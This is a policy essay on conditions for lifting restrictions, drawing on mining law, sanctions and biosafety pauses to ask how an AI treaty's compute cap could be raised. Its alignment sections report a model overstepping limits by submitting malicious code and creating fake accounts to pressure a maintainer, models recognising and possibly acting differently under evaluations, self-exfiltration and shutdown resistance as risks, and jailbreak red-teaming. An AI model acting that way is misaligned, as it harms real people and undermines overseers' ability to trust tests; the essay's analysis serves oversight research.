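Wisconsin's 1998 mining law was much more precise. It covered metal mines in sulphide ore, which can release acid when exposed to air and water. Before the state could issue a permit, the applicant had to show that a mine in similar acid-producing rock in the United States or Canada had operated for at least ten years without polluting surface water or groundwater, and that such a mine had been closed for at least ten years without polluting them. The Department of Natural Resources had to verify the evidence for both. Pollution meant a breach of environmental law established in a legal proceeding, so officials did not have to judge how much contamination was too much.

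Wisconsin issued no permit for a new sulphide mine while the law, known as "Prove It First", was in force. Governor Scott Walker signed a repeal in December 2017, and it took effect in July 2018. Supporters of the repeal argued that the law had become a permanent ban and that mining methods had improved. They pointed to the Flambeau copper mine in northern Wisconsin, but it had extracted ore for only about four years, so it could not pass the law's ten-year operating test. Opponents answered that the state had required only evidence that mines could operate and close cleanly, and that the industry's difficulty in supplying it was the best argument for the law.

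The law required evidence about the actual danger and set a clear threshold. But a mine using a new method would have had to open, operate, close and then stay closed for ten years before it could serve as the closed example, so the evidence would always come from old technology. MIRI's "years-long" record of success in alignment could have a similar problem, because AI methods change much faster than mining methods.

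The Wisconsin law also made its own condition harder to meet by blocking new mines in the state that might have served as examples. Mines elsewhere in the United States and Canada could still qualify. If every state and province had copied the law, applicants would have had to rely on evidence from mines already built. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would leave no place where it could be built to provide evidence, and a similar difficulty arises when a condition for lifting a restriction requires tests on AI systems that nobody may build.

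Article 155 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) provided for a conference to review the rules on deep-seabed mining, but only fifteen years after commercial production began. A limit on nickel production from the seabed was to last for 25 years or until the conference ended, whichever came first. Several industrial countries disliked the rules, and no company started commercial mining. To the extent that the rules discouraged mining, they also postponed the review that might have changed them. In 1994, states agreed to set aside both the conference and the production limit, and to let the international seabed authority review the rules at any time.

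### Four types of failure

| Type of failure | Example | Obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A veto for each named party | Nuclear test ban | Nine of 44 states have not ratified | Not in force |
| A political test added to a technical one | Whaling moratorium | No agreement on supervision | Moratorium still in force |
| An open-ended standard | California's nuclear ban | No approved and "demonstrated" disposal technology | Ban still in force in September 2026 |
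| A condition that the restriction itself obstructs | Wisconsin's mining law; Article 155 | Too little of the activity to supply evidence or trigger a review | Repeal in 2017; replacement in 1994 |

The types overlap. California's law also gives the federal government something close to a veto, and the whaling dispute lasted partly because "effective" inspection was an open-ended standard.

A treaty can set conditions for taking effect without giving any named party a veto. The Paris Agreement required ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and it entered into force within a year of its adoption. The test ban could have used a similar formula, but a ban without the main nuclear powers would have been worth much less. The same choice arises in deciding how an AI treaty's limits can be lifted. MIRI's draft gives vetoes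 to two states rather than 44, which improves the odds of lifting a limit, but those two states have the most to gain from holding each other back.

To prevent the whaling problem, the parties could agree on all the requirements at the outset and require a new vote to add any more. A later addition may be sensible, as inspection was after the Soviet fraud, so the list can't be entirely closed. But whoever wants to add a requirement should have to win that vote, instead of withholding consent to the final package. The UN sanctions on Iraq raised a similar dispute over late additions.

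California's law included a named body, deadlines and a default, as drafters of AI agreements are advised to do, but the deadlines began only after a positive finding. A better clause would also require the body to report every year or two on whether the standard was met and, if not, what was missing. The underlying problem would be no easier to solve, but the reports would show whether the delay was due to a lack of scientific progress or to the agency no longer reviewing the question.

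If a condition for lifting a restriction requires a track record from the prohibited activity, someone needs permission to create one. Wisconsin could have licensed one small mine under close supervision, with enough money set aside to clean up after it. MIRI's defenders similarly expect the governing body to grant extra compute to safety projects. A polluting mine would have damaged one watershed, but the harm from a failed experiment with superintelligence might spread beyond the project that ran it.

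## Which past restrictions were lifted when their conditions were met?

Conditions for lifting restrictions have worked in some cases. The United States ended its main sanctions on South Africa in 1991, and the United Nations ended most of its sanctions on Iran in 2016, each after the target government had taken steps on an agreed list. Biologists ended a moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments in 1975, and the US government ended a pause on funding risky virus research in 2017. These few cases were chosen because the restrictions ended, so they can suggest what helps but not how often such conditions succeed.

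### Sanctions on South Africa

In October 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and imposed sanctions that included bans on new investment in South Africa and on imports of its coal, uranium and steel. Under US Congress' *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986* (1986), the main sanctions "shall terminate" if the South African government did five things:

1. released Nelson Mandela and all those "persecuted for their political beliefs or detained unduly without trial"
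2. repealed the state of emergency and released everyone held under it
3. unbanned democratic parties and let people of all races take part in politics
4. repealed the Group Areas Act, which segregated housing, and the Population Registration Act, which classified people by race, and introduced nothing else with the same purposes
5. agreed to negotiate in good faith, without preconditions, with "truly representative members of the black majority"

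Much of this list could be checked with a yes or no, since anyone could see whether Mandela was still in prison or whether a named statute was still in force. By June 1991 South Africa had repealed both statutes, and President George H. W. Bush said that only the release of political prisoners remained, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *President Bush Expected to Lift Sanctions Against South Africa*. On 10 July he announced that the sanctions were over, telling reporters, "I had no flexibility" (transcript, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). Congress put up little resistance, which Human Rights Watch's *South Africa* attributes largely to members' belief that the reforms met the Act's specific standards.

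Bush had more flexibility than he claimed, because his administration decided who counted as a political prisoner. It counted people jailed for their beliefs but not those convicted of violent crimes under due process. Human Rights Watch accepts that human rights groups use similar definitions, but notes that the South African government and the African National Congress (ANC) had agreed on a broader one in 1990. By that standard, more than 700 prisoners remained. The administration also left out 166 people held in Bophuthatswana, a "homeland" that South Africa treated as independent, although the Act names Bophuthatswana in its definition of South Africa. A president who wanted to keep the sanctions could have cited those prisoners with at least as good a legal case.

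Other conditions were also open to dispute. The ANC said that political violence made free political activity impossible. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *South African Regime Must Keep Up Progress*, noted a new law that let residents keep out unwanted newcomers on the basis of "norms and standards". That law was hard to reconcile with the fourth condition.

The Act's stated purpose was a non-racial democracy, but its five conditions did not include votes for black South Africans, who still could not vote when the sanctions ended. Some anti-apartheid leaders wanted to keep the sanctions until black South Africans could vote, and South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, thanked Bush for resisting pressure to "shift the goal post", according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Hails Move as Big Step to Acceptance* (1991). The five conditions were in a statute, so adding a sixth would have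 taken another statute, whereas governments in the whaling talks could add demands by withholding their consent.

The United States also kept some leverage through the arms embargo, the restrictions on International Monetary Fund loans, and sanctions imposed by 28 states and 92 cities, all of which stayed in place. In effect, easily checked acts were enough to end the main sanctions, but the rest of the law stayed in force until the outcome Congress wanted was reached. The Act's last provisions ended on 8 June 1994, when the president certified that a government chosen in free, non-racial elections had taken office, according to the US Code (2020).

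The Act also allowed the president to suspend sanctions with one condition still unmet, though Bush did not need this provision. South Africa had to release the prisoners, meet three of the other four conditions and make "substantial progress" towards ending apartheid. The president could then suspend sanctions after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution against it.

### The Iran nuclear agreement

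In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The European External Action Service's *Annex V* sets out the stages, counted from "Adoption Day" in October 2015.

| Stage | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Day | Inspectors verify that Iran has taken the listed steps | Reached on 16 January 2016 |
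| Transition Day | Eight years pass, or inspectors conclude that all nuclear material in Iran remains in peaceful use, whichever is earlier | The date came in October 2023, but the European Union kept its remaining sanctions |
| Termination Day | Ten years pass and the old UN sanctions have not returned | UN sanctions returned about three weeks before the date |

The first stage depended on things inspectors could count or see. Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also had to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and disable the core of its Arak reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed in its *January 2016 Board Report* (2016) that Iran had taken the required actions.

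Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, the earlier UN sanctions ended automatically when the Council received that report. The Council did not vote again, so none of its permanent members could veto the relief.

The second stage required a much harder judgement. To reach its "Broader Conclusion", the IAEA must be satisfied about material that a state may have hidden as well as material it has declared. The eight-year alternative meant that undecided inspectors could not postpone relief forever, but also that relief could fall due without any finding that the programme was peaceful.

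Resolution 2231 made it just as easy to bring sanctions back. Any state in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto the continuation, so under this "snapback" a veto could restore sanctions instead of blocking them. This probably made the initial relief easier to accept, since a government that feared Iranian cheating did not have to persuade Russia or China to restore sanctions.

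In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Trump objected to the agreement's expiry dates and to matters it didn't cover, such as Iran's missiles. Iran lost much of the sanctions relief even though it had met the conditions for it, and in 2019 it began to exceed the agreed limits.

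France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, less than two months before their power to do so would have expired. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran said it had made workable proposals. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*), and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

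Russia and China could not block the snapback, but they still dispute its effect. A year later they ended the mandate for independent monitoring of the sanctions, arguing that the 2015 deal had removed all UN measures (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

IAEA inspectors have lost much of their access to Iran's nuclear sites. Israel and the United States bombed some of the sites in June 2025, and more were hit in a war that began in February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities and calls safe access "materially impossible". On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Even if a later government is cooperative,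 a condition that relies on inspection cannot be met until inspectors can return.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards of the resulting molecules or until "adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread".

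The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments could end once the hazards were better evaluated or there were adequate ways to contain them. When about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, nobody had measured the hazards, so they relied on containment. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk, using secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but a few experiments stayed off limits. Part of this containment was not yet available, because the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had yet to breed a suitably weak strain.

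The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment. In 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that researchers could not accidentally turn the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also tested a deliberate worst case in a maximum-containment laboratory. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, although one form of the copied DNA still infected some mice.

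NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in several rounds from 1978, and by the early 1980s they exempted most routine experiments. The historian Susan Wright argues that commercial and scientific competition drove the changes as much as the evidence did, and that the Falmouth meeting left some hazards unresolved. Both competition and evidence could have played a part, since the evidence did point towards lower risk and the people assessing it had good reason to welcome that finding.

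This is the only one of the four cases in which the rules were relaxed partly because of experiments on the feared danger itself. Unlike Wisconsin's mining law, the restriction allowed such experiments. An AI treaty could also permit tests of risky models under strict containment, but the results would be harder to interpret because a model, unlike a bacterium, might behave well only during tests.

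### The pause on virus research

In October 2014, after safety lapses involving anthrax and smallpox at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy based on a broad review. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said the pause had stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH had allowed to resume as exceptions.

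The US health department adopted the policy on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Under the policy, a panel would review the riskiest proposals before the department funded them. It would ask, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

Setting up a procedure was enough to meet the condition, even though nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. This made the condition easy to satisfy and check, but its benefit depended entirely on how well the panel worked. The department kept the reviewers' names secret, and only a handful of projects ever reached them, partly because the funding agency decided which ones to refer.

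The Covid-19 pandemic revived the argument over this research, and in May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, to last at least until the government had revised or replaced that policy. The order set a 120-day deadline, which passed in September without a new policy. By then NIH had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The second pause thus had almost the same condition as the first, and the government again had to both meet the condition and judge whether it had been met.

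### What the four cases share

In all four cases, outsiders could observe parts of the conditions, but only the Iran agreement named an independent judge. The Anti-Apartheid Act did not say who should decide whether South Africa had met its five conditions, so Bush made that decision by executive order. Each relaxation left some control in place. Sanctions on Iran could snap back, NIH could tighten its guidelines again, and the United States kept its arms embargo on South Africa.

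In all four cases, the people deciding also wanted to lift the restrictions. The Los Angeles Times described Bush as "never a fan of sanctions". The six powers had just spent years negotiating the deal with Iran, the biologists wanted to do their experiments, and NIH wanted to fund its grantees. Their wishes may explain the outcome better than the drafting of the conditions does. California drafted its nuclear law carefully, but the ban has lasted fifty years. None of the four cases shows a well-written condition forcing a reluctant government to lift a restriction.

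Resolution 2231 offers a partial way around that problem. The Security Council voted once, in July 2015, while its members were willing, and sanctions were to be lifted later, when inspectors reported that Iran had met the conditions. States negotiating an AI agreement could likewise approve a higher compute cap in advance, to take effect when a technical body reports that the parties have met the test. But the Iran agreement is also the only one of the four that had to hold among rival states, and its largest member left within three years of signing.

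Another reason for caution in applying these cases to AI is that most of the conditions could be met without a scientific discovery. South Africa could release prisoners, Iran could remove centrifuges and the US government could adopt a policy. Only the loosening of the DNA guidelines depended on experimental results. States could base an AI condition on acts within their power, such as opening data centres to inspectors, and be fairly confident of meeting it. But they might then raise the cap without knowing any better whether the larger models would be safe.

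## Can proof that alignment works be the condition?

Before raising a compute cap, states most want to know whether larger models will reliably do what their developers and users intend. A condition that tested alignment directly would address this question. Finke sketches several such tests, and other researchers have suggested more. The thresholds in this table are only illustrations.

| Test | Quantity | Imaginable threshold |
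|---|---|---|
| Mathematical guarantee | Existence of a proof | A computer-checked proof that the system meets a written specification |
| Paid attackers | Expert hours needed to defeat the safeguards | No general method found in 10,000 hours |
| Complete explanation | Share of the model's behaviour that known internal features explain | 99.9% |
| Behavioural tests | Rate of prohibited actions | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials |
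| Expert council | Votes | Three quarters of the members |
| Safety case | Reviewers' judgement of an argument | Acceptance by an independent panel |

### Mathematical guarantees

A proof would be the strongest evidence. In 2023 Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that researchers extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and rewrite them as code that comes with a proof that it is safe. A computer can check such a proof quickly, even if finding it took years. David Dalrymple and colleagues described a more general scheme in 2024. It needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system stays within the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Finke suggests that a condition for lifting restrictions could require guarantees for a class of systems that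 would deliver a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI.

Nobody can yet prove that alignment works for a frontier model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, considers quantitative guarantees not yet practical for such systems. Two recent theorems also limit what proofs could achieve. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour above a certain complexity. A behaviour's complexity here is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends this line of work to AI agents.

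Despite the theorems, a lift condition could still require proof. A treaty would need proofs only for the systems that developers want to build, not for every safe system that could exist, and each of those systems could come with its own certificate. Specifying what to prove is harder. Engineers can write down a minimum stopping distance for a self-driving car, but nobody has written an equivalent specification for "does not deceive its operators". Better theorem provers would help only once that specification exists.

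### Resistance to paid attackers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the closed test behind Finke's paid-attacker condition, in which nobody broke a protected model on all ten questions. Anthropic protected a Claude model with classifiers, which are AI models that screen its inputs and outputs. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets detailed answers to forbidden questions. The questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and the attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on them (range 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the graders required similar detail, the best attacker succeeded on six questions.

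One attacker did seem to succeed, but benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier flagged the output. Anthropic attributed this to the surrounding infrastructure, not the classifiers. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a treaty inspectorate should probably count it as a failure, since a real attacker could exploit a fault in either part.

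The inspectorate would also have to specify how useful the system must remain, because a model that refuses every request would pass. Anthropic's prototype refused many harmless requests. A later version blocked more than 95% of attacks in automated tests, compared with 14% without classifiers. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

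The field has made the clearest progress on this candidate. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Outsiders can also run the test. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank British and American government testers and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the successor system.

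Even 10,000 hours would be a short trial, however. A service with a million users who each spend an hour a week on it logs that much use in under two hours, though few of those users are trying to break it. More importantly, the test measures whether people can misuse a model, and a model with harmful aims of its own could pass it. The test could be part of a condition for lifting restrictions, but passing it would not prove that a model is aligned.

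### Explaining outputs by internal features

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal computation. One long-standing hope was to list every "feature", or distinct concept, that the computation uses and to establish when each one arises. If the list were complete and explained the outputs, inspectors could look for hidden aims directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. Finke notes that there is no agreed, precise version of this test.

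Two leading teams have since moved away from the goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more immediate problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, and now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the company needed tools to investigate misbehaviour that was already happening. The need for such tools is growing because newer models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps.

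Anthropic's newer tools give partial explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a model. The first turns the numbers inside the original model into a sentence, and the second tries to recover the numbers from that sentence. Training rewards accurate recovery but does not directly reward truthful sentences, so a description that reads well may still mislead. Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough yet to be a main line of defence.

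Some researchers think the original goal is closer than these teams assume. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled for mostly fixable reasons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers at Goodfire, where Cammarata works, removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This is encouraging, but nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on those labs' unpublished designs.

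Understanding most of a model may not be enough to justify lifting restrictions. A model might need a plan to deceive its operators only once in a million conversations, and the neurons involved would hardly affect its average error. A threshold of 99.9% could therefore leave out the neurons that inspectors most need to see.

### Why a suspicious model weakens the evidence

Inspectors could instead observe how a model behaves, but frontier models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

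Passing a test is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model would probably have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned model breaks the rules half the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspects a test, its chance of passing all twenty tests is about one in a million. If it suspects 96% of the tests, it breaks the rules in only 2% of them, and its chance of passing all twenty is about two in three, so twenty passes would give inspectors very little evidence of alignment.

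The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and it can act the same either way, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its written principles. What matters is how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and that is poorly known. Anthropic found internal signs connecting awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changed those choices.

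Counting how often a model mentions a test would not solve the problem. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealment, which would make the problem harder to detect as it got worse.

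Tests are still informative when a model fails them. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless recommends treating such conduct as important evidence of misalignment. In the paper's reconstructions, the model frequently attacked even where it said,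 when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Behavioural tests are therefore better at showing that a restriction should stay than that it can end. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or greater awareness of the test. American and Chinese inspectors would face the same question, and would trust each other much less than Anthropic and AISI do.

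### Expert councils

If no single test is good enough, the parties could ask experts to judge all the evidence. Finke imagines a council of AI safety experts that meets regularly and must approve any relaxation. The council might estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, with and without the agreement. The sensible rule would end the agreement once it no longer made much difference to that likelihood. Finke's wording would instead end it if it made catastrophe substantially less likely, which must be a slip, since that is when the agreement does the most good.

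Finke gives two reasons governments might reject such a council. A government might care most about unemployment while the council concentrated on AI that escapes human control. The governments might also agree among themselves but be more or less cautious than the council. Either way, they would be handing a decision about national power to people who did not share their priorities, and some would refuse to sign.

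Finke also considers limiting the council to judging solutions to a fixed list of research problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Experts from rival countries could probably agree on a list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and describes a high level of agreement on priorities. Two of those priorities would suit the list: evaluations that still work when a model can recognise a test, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

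Agreeing on the answers would be harder. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but there is no comparable procedure for deciding whether an evaluation "still works". Researchers might also solve every problem on the list and find that the danger that mattered was not on it.

### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case can combine all these kinds of evidence in one argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries adopted it later.

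Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what such an argument looks like for frontier AI. One of its main claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support the claim:

- experience with earlier models
- experience with training processes designed to cause trouble
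- the particular training that these models received
- an assessment of the models' alignment

On their own, two of these support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Models' awareness of being tested could undermine at least two of them, because it affects assessments of both old and new models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

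Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, object that AI safety cases usually come too late. Developers build a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests are one part of the argument for their safety. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what has already happened. A treaty could require developers to start the case before training, but they still don't know which training decisions produce an aligned model.

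The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes a more fundamental objection. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.
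2. Auditors will therefore rely on unprincipled judgements, and their conclusions will be confusing and controversial.
3. Companies and governments will press hard for progress to continue.
4. Auditors will therefore probably approve dangerous models, which will then carry an official stamp of approval.

The first step is the strongest, given the state of the tests above. The last depends on who is pressuring the reviewers. Westover has American companies in mind, whose auditors would mostly hear from people who want to proceed. Under a treaty, a government that wanted to hold back a rival could use the same lack of standards to reject every safety case. Westover also mentions the danger of a pause that lasts too long.

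Westover's preferred alternative has the same problem. It includes trying to get an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, and someone would have to judge when that science existed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is more optimistic. He argues that the size of the risks depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and hold back their models, and that "with the right choices, we can make [the risks] very small". He would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

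The two sides agree on much of this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports the assessments, the tests and the evaluators, but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably international coordination. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it, but concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Much of the disagreement is about whether success with today's models will carry over to stronger ones.

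### From permitted models to stronger ones

Under a compute cap, researchers can gather evidence only from models below the cap, but the decision to raise it concerns models above it. Bridge designers can extrapolate to longer spans because they have a theory of how loads change with length, but there is no comparable theory of how a model's aims change as it grows. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". These traits also don't change in a consistent direction, since extrapolating from Mythos 5 would have wrongly predicted that its successors would behave worse.

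A failure can also have worse consequences when the model is more capable. If a weak model tries to copy itself to an outside server, it will probably fail and leave a record. A stronger model might succeed and erase the record. Stronger models may also be harder to inspect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

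One reply is that inspectors could narrow the gap with graded experiments. They could permit a slightly larger model under containment, write down beforehand how they expect it to behave, and compare their predictions with the results. A series of correct predictions would be evidence that their methods work beyond the models on which they developed them.

Only a long series of successful predictions would establish much. Suppose every step carries the same unknown chance of a dangerous surprise. After three steps without one, that chance could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten, it could be as high as 26%, and after thirty, about 10%. Smaller steps allow more predictions, but each covers less of the distance to the models the parties eventually want to build. The calculation also assumes that inspectors would notice a surprise, which is doubtful if the model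 picks up signs that it is being tested.

Testing the inspectors could help with that last problem. One team deliberately misaligns a model, and another tries to find the flaw without knowing what was done. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with their tool did better than agents without it on a benchmark of this kind. A treaty could require auditors to find, say, 19 of 20 planted flaws, and American and Chinese teams could plant them for each other. This is probably the most practical alignment test available now, because it produces a number that both sides can check. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

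Graded experiments could reasonably support a small increase in the cap, to a level where people could still shut the model down if the predictions proved wrong. They offer much less support for ending the cap, because at some point the next model might be able to resist shutdown, and all the earlier experiments would have involved models that could not.

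## Can a maximum tolerable risk be the condition?

Governments license reactors and airliners by setting a maximum acceptable probability of disaster and requiring evidence that the real probability is lower. An AI treaty could similarly raise the cap once the Inspectorate judged that larger models had less than, say, a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Because this condition tolerates some risk, it doesn't require proof of alignment, but the Inspectorate would need a way to measure the risk.

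### Limits in three industries

The best-known figure in American nuclear regulation is one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put this figure in a trial policy in 1983 and dropped it from the final policy in 1986, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). In 1990 the Commission called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", but decided that calculations of such risks were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

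The 1986 policy limits harm to a plant's neighbours instead. An average person within a mile should not face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that exceeds 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The limit for cancer deaths within ten miles is 0.1% of the risk of cancer death from all other causes. If about 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first limit is 1 in 2 million a year.

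*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three bands. HSE rules out risks in the top band whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. That band begins at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. In the middle band, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE regards risks in the lowest band, usually those below 1 in a million a year, as insignificant. The scheme goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant. In 1986 its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said the evaluation should be based on public opinion.

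In aviation, any failure that would normally destroy the aircraft should have a probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the figure to the British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
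2. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours.

An AI inspectorate could imitate the second and third steps, but the first relied on experience of real accidents.

### Fault trees and operating records

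Engineers calculate such rates with fault trees. They start with a disaster, such as a reactor core losing its cooling, and work down to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would cause it. The numbers at the bottom of the tree come from records of how often pumps, valves and generators have failed.

Suppose cooling fails only if two pumps both fail, and each fails on 1 in 100 occasions. If the failures are independent, cooling fails on 1 in 10,000 occasions. If a flood also disables both pumps on 1 in 1,000 occasions, cooling fails about eleven times as often. An analyst who forgot about floods could not discover this from the records of individual pumps. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators and three cores melted.

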